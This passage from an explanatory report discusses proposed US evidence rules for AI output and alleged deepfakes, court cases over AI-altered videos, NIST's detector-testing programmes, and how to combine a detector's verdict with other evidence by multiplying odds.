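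Under the draft, a party offering AI output without an expert would have to show that the output helps the judge or jury, rests on sufficient data and comes from reliable methods, and that those methods were reliably applied to the case. The party would normally need an expert to establish this, though in exceptional circumstances other proof could be enough, such as convincing validation tests with a low error rate.

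The committee's accompanying note lists questions for the judge, including whether the training data represent the population involved in the case, whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, whether independent evaluators can obtain access, and whether someone can reproduce the output. A detector trained only on FF++ would be hard to defend on the first question if the person in the video were African or Indian, because few of that dataset's real videos show people from either group.

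The note also distinguishes transparency from interpretability. If nobody can explain how a system reaches its results, a court should usually find that the party hasn't proved it reliable. But the party can overcome this by having an expert describe the training and by presenting validation studies that show a low error rate. For a neural network such as GenD, good documentation could therefore partly make up for results that no one can explain.

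Rule 901(b)(9) already covers evidence from a process or system and calls for proof that the process or system produces an accurate result, but the standard of proof is lower. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* discusses a proposal to abolish the rule on the grounds that it conflates authenticity with reliability. The committee's adviser warned that abolishing it could make simple machine output harder to authenticate.

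A separate draft, Rule 901(c), deals with videos that one side calls a deepfake. It has two steps:

1. The party challenging the video must present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that generative AI fabricated it, at least in part. The bare claim isn't enough.
2. The party offering the video must then show that it is more likely than not authentic. Normally that party needs only enough evidence for a jury to be able to find it authentic.

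A detector's score could matter at both steps, but the draft doesn't specify how much weight to give it. If a judge accepted Hive's 96.9% as sufficient at the first step, a false alarm would put a genuine video under the stricter standard. The protections in Rule 707 might not prevent this, because most evidence rules don't bind a judge deciding whether to admit an item.

Neither draft is in force. An earlier version of Rule 707 drew more than 70 written comments, according to the May agenda of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026). Some commenters thought there was no problem to solve yet. Others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, replied that parties already present AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. In May 2026 the committee decided to consult technical specialists before going further. It also saw no current need for Rule 901(c) but wants to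 keep it ready in case that changes.

One reason for waiting was a survey in which only 15 of 931 judges reported a deepfake challenge, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). The survey can't count fakes that nobody challenged, so it is a better measure of how often evidence is disputed than of how often courts are deceived. At the committee's hearing on 15 October, representatives of OpenAI and Meta warned that it will become harder to establish whether audio and video are authentic. IBTimes UK put that warning most starkly in its headline, *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026). Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) reports that officials were nonetheless moving towards shelving the AI rules by early November.

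Judges decide disputes over alleged deepfakes under existing rules. Blakes' *When The Evidence Is The Suspect* (2026), a law firm's account of new guidance from the Canadian Judicial Council, describes two cases. In *Mendones v. Cushman and Wakefield*, a California judge noticed robotic speakers whose mouths didn't match their words, concluded that the plaintiffs had submitted AI-altered evidence and dismissed their case. The judge also suspected other exhibits but lacked the time, money and expertise for a forensic examination. In *R. v. Flett*, a Canadian court rejected a claim that Snapchat videos of the accused with a handgun were deepfakes, partly because witnesses confirmed that the videos matched the accused's appearance on arrest.

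Visible flaws were enough to expose the fake in the California case, but they won't be enough when fakes are better. Courts that can't afford an expert are the most likely to be tempted to use a cheap online detector.

### Government test programmes

NIST is preparing guidance for forensic examiners who use detectors. NIST's *Guardians of Forensic Evidence* describes a plan to teach examiners to test tools themselves on material like their own casework. A "Challenge Kit" would give them sample media, scoring software and a guide to writing reports that can withstand scrutiny in court. The test files should include poor surveillance footage, media compressed by social networks, and fakes from generators newer than those in the training data. NIST also wants examiners to repeat the tests periodically and after every software update.

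Such testing fits the idea that trustworthiness depends on the use, because a police laboratory would measure performance on police evidence. It is also a heavy burden for small laboratories. To show that a detector's false positive rate is below 1%, an examiner would need to test about 300 relevant genuine videos without a false alarm.

The plan relies on AUC and the ROC curve, but a report to a court would need the error rates at the threshold the examiner used. The guidance was still in development when NIST last updated its description in August 2026, and the kit is training material, so a buyer can't yet look for a detector that has passed a NIST examination.

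A second project, NIST's *GenAI*, is building a benchmark from images of AI-generated people. Researchers swap their faces and bodies, add alterations meant to defeat detectors, and use face-recognition software to check that the results are convincing. Using synthetic people protects privacy but makes false alarms hard to measure, because a detector that recognises fully generated images could flag a picture even before its face is swapped. Unless the benchmark also includes genuine photographs of people, it can't measure how often a detector would wrongly flag them.

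### Detection as one input

Better detectors would still have limits. A genuine video with a false date or place can mislead as badly as a fake, but it contains no trace of AI for a detector to find. Sometimes another check prevents the harm without any detection, as in the attempt to impersonate a Ferrari executive. If generators eventually leave little evidence in the file, as the warnings from OpenAI and Meta imply, people will have to rely even more on checking the source.

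This is a good argument against acting on a score alone, but the score can still be useful. NIST said in a November 2024 report that reliable detection can reduce harm when it is part of sound technical and social arrangements. Rawad Baroud, the chief executive of ZeroGPT, told NewsGuard that journalists should combine the tool's results with source checks, reverse image searches and publication history. *AI-Generated Misinformation Reaches Unprecedented Levels Amid U.S.-Israel-Iran Conflict* reports that NewsGuard itself uses Hive for first assessments but never relies on one tool.

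The other inputs have limits too. A file's metadata can record where it came from, but social platforms often strip it out. A digital signature can show who vouched for the metadata and whether it has changed since, but the NIST report points out that the signer may have been wrong.

A user can combine a verdict with other evidence by multiplying odds. A "fake" verdict from a detector that flags 90% of fakes and 5% of real videos multiplies the odds of a fake by 90 ÷ 5 = 18. If the odds start even, the probability of a fake rises from 50% to 95%. Suppose a journalist then finds independent photographs of the same event, and such photographs are 100 times as likely to turn up if the video is genuine. The odds of a fake fall to 18 to 100, which is a probability of about 15%.

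The calculation requires the pieces of evidence to be independent. A café's own photographs meet this condition, but a second detector may not, because the same blurred background could cause both detectors to make the same mistake. The calculation also requires a false positive rate for similar videos. If the detector flags 30% of genuine videos that have been through heavy compression and a phone's portrait mode, its verdict multiplies the odds by only 3. The probability of a fake is then 75% before the journalist finds the photographs and about 3% afterwards.
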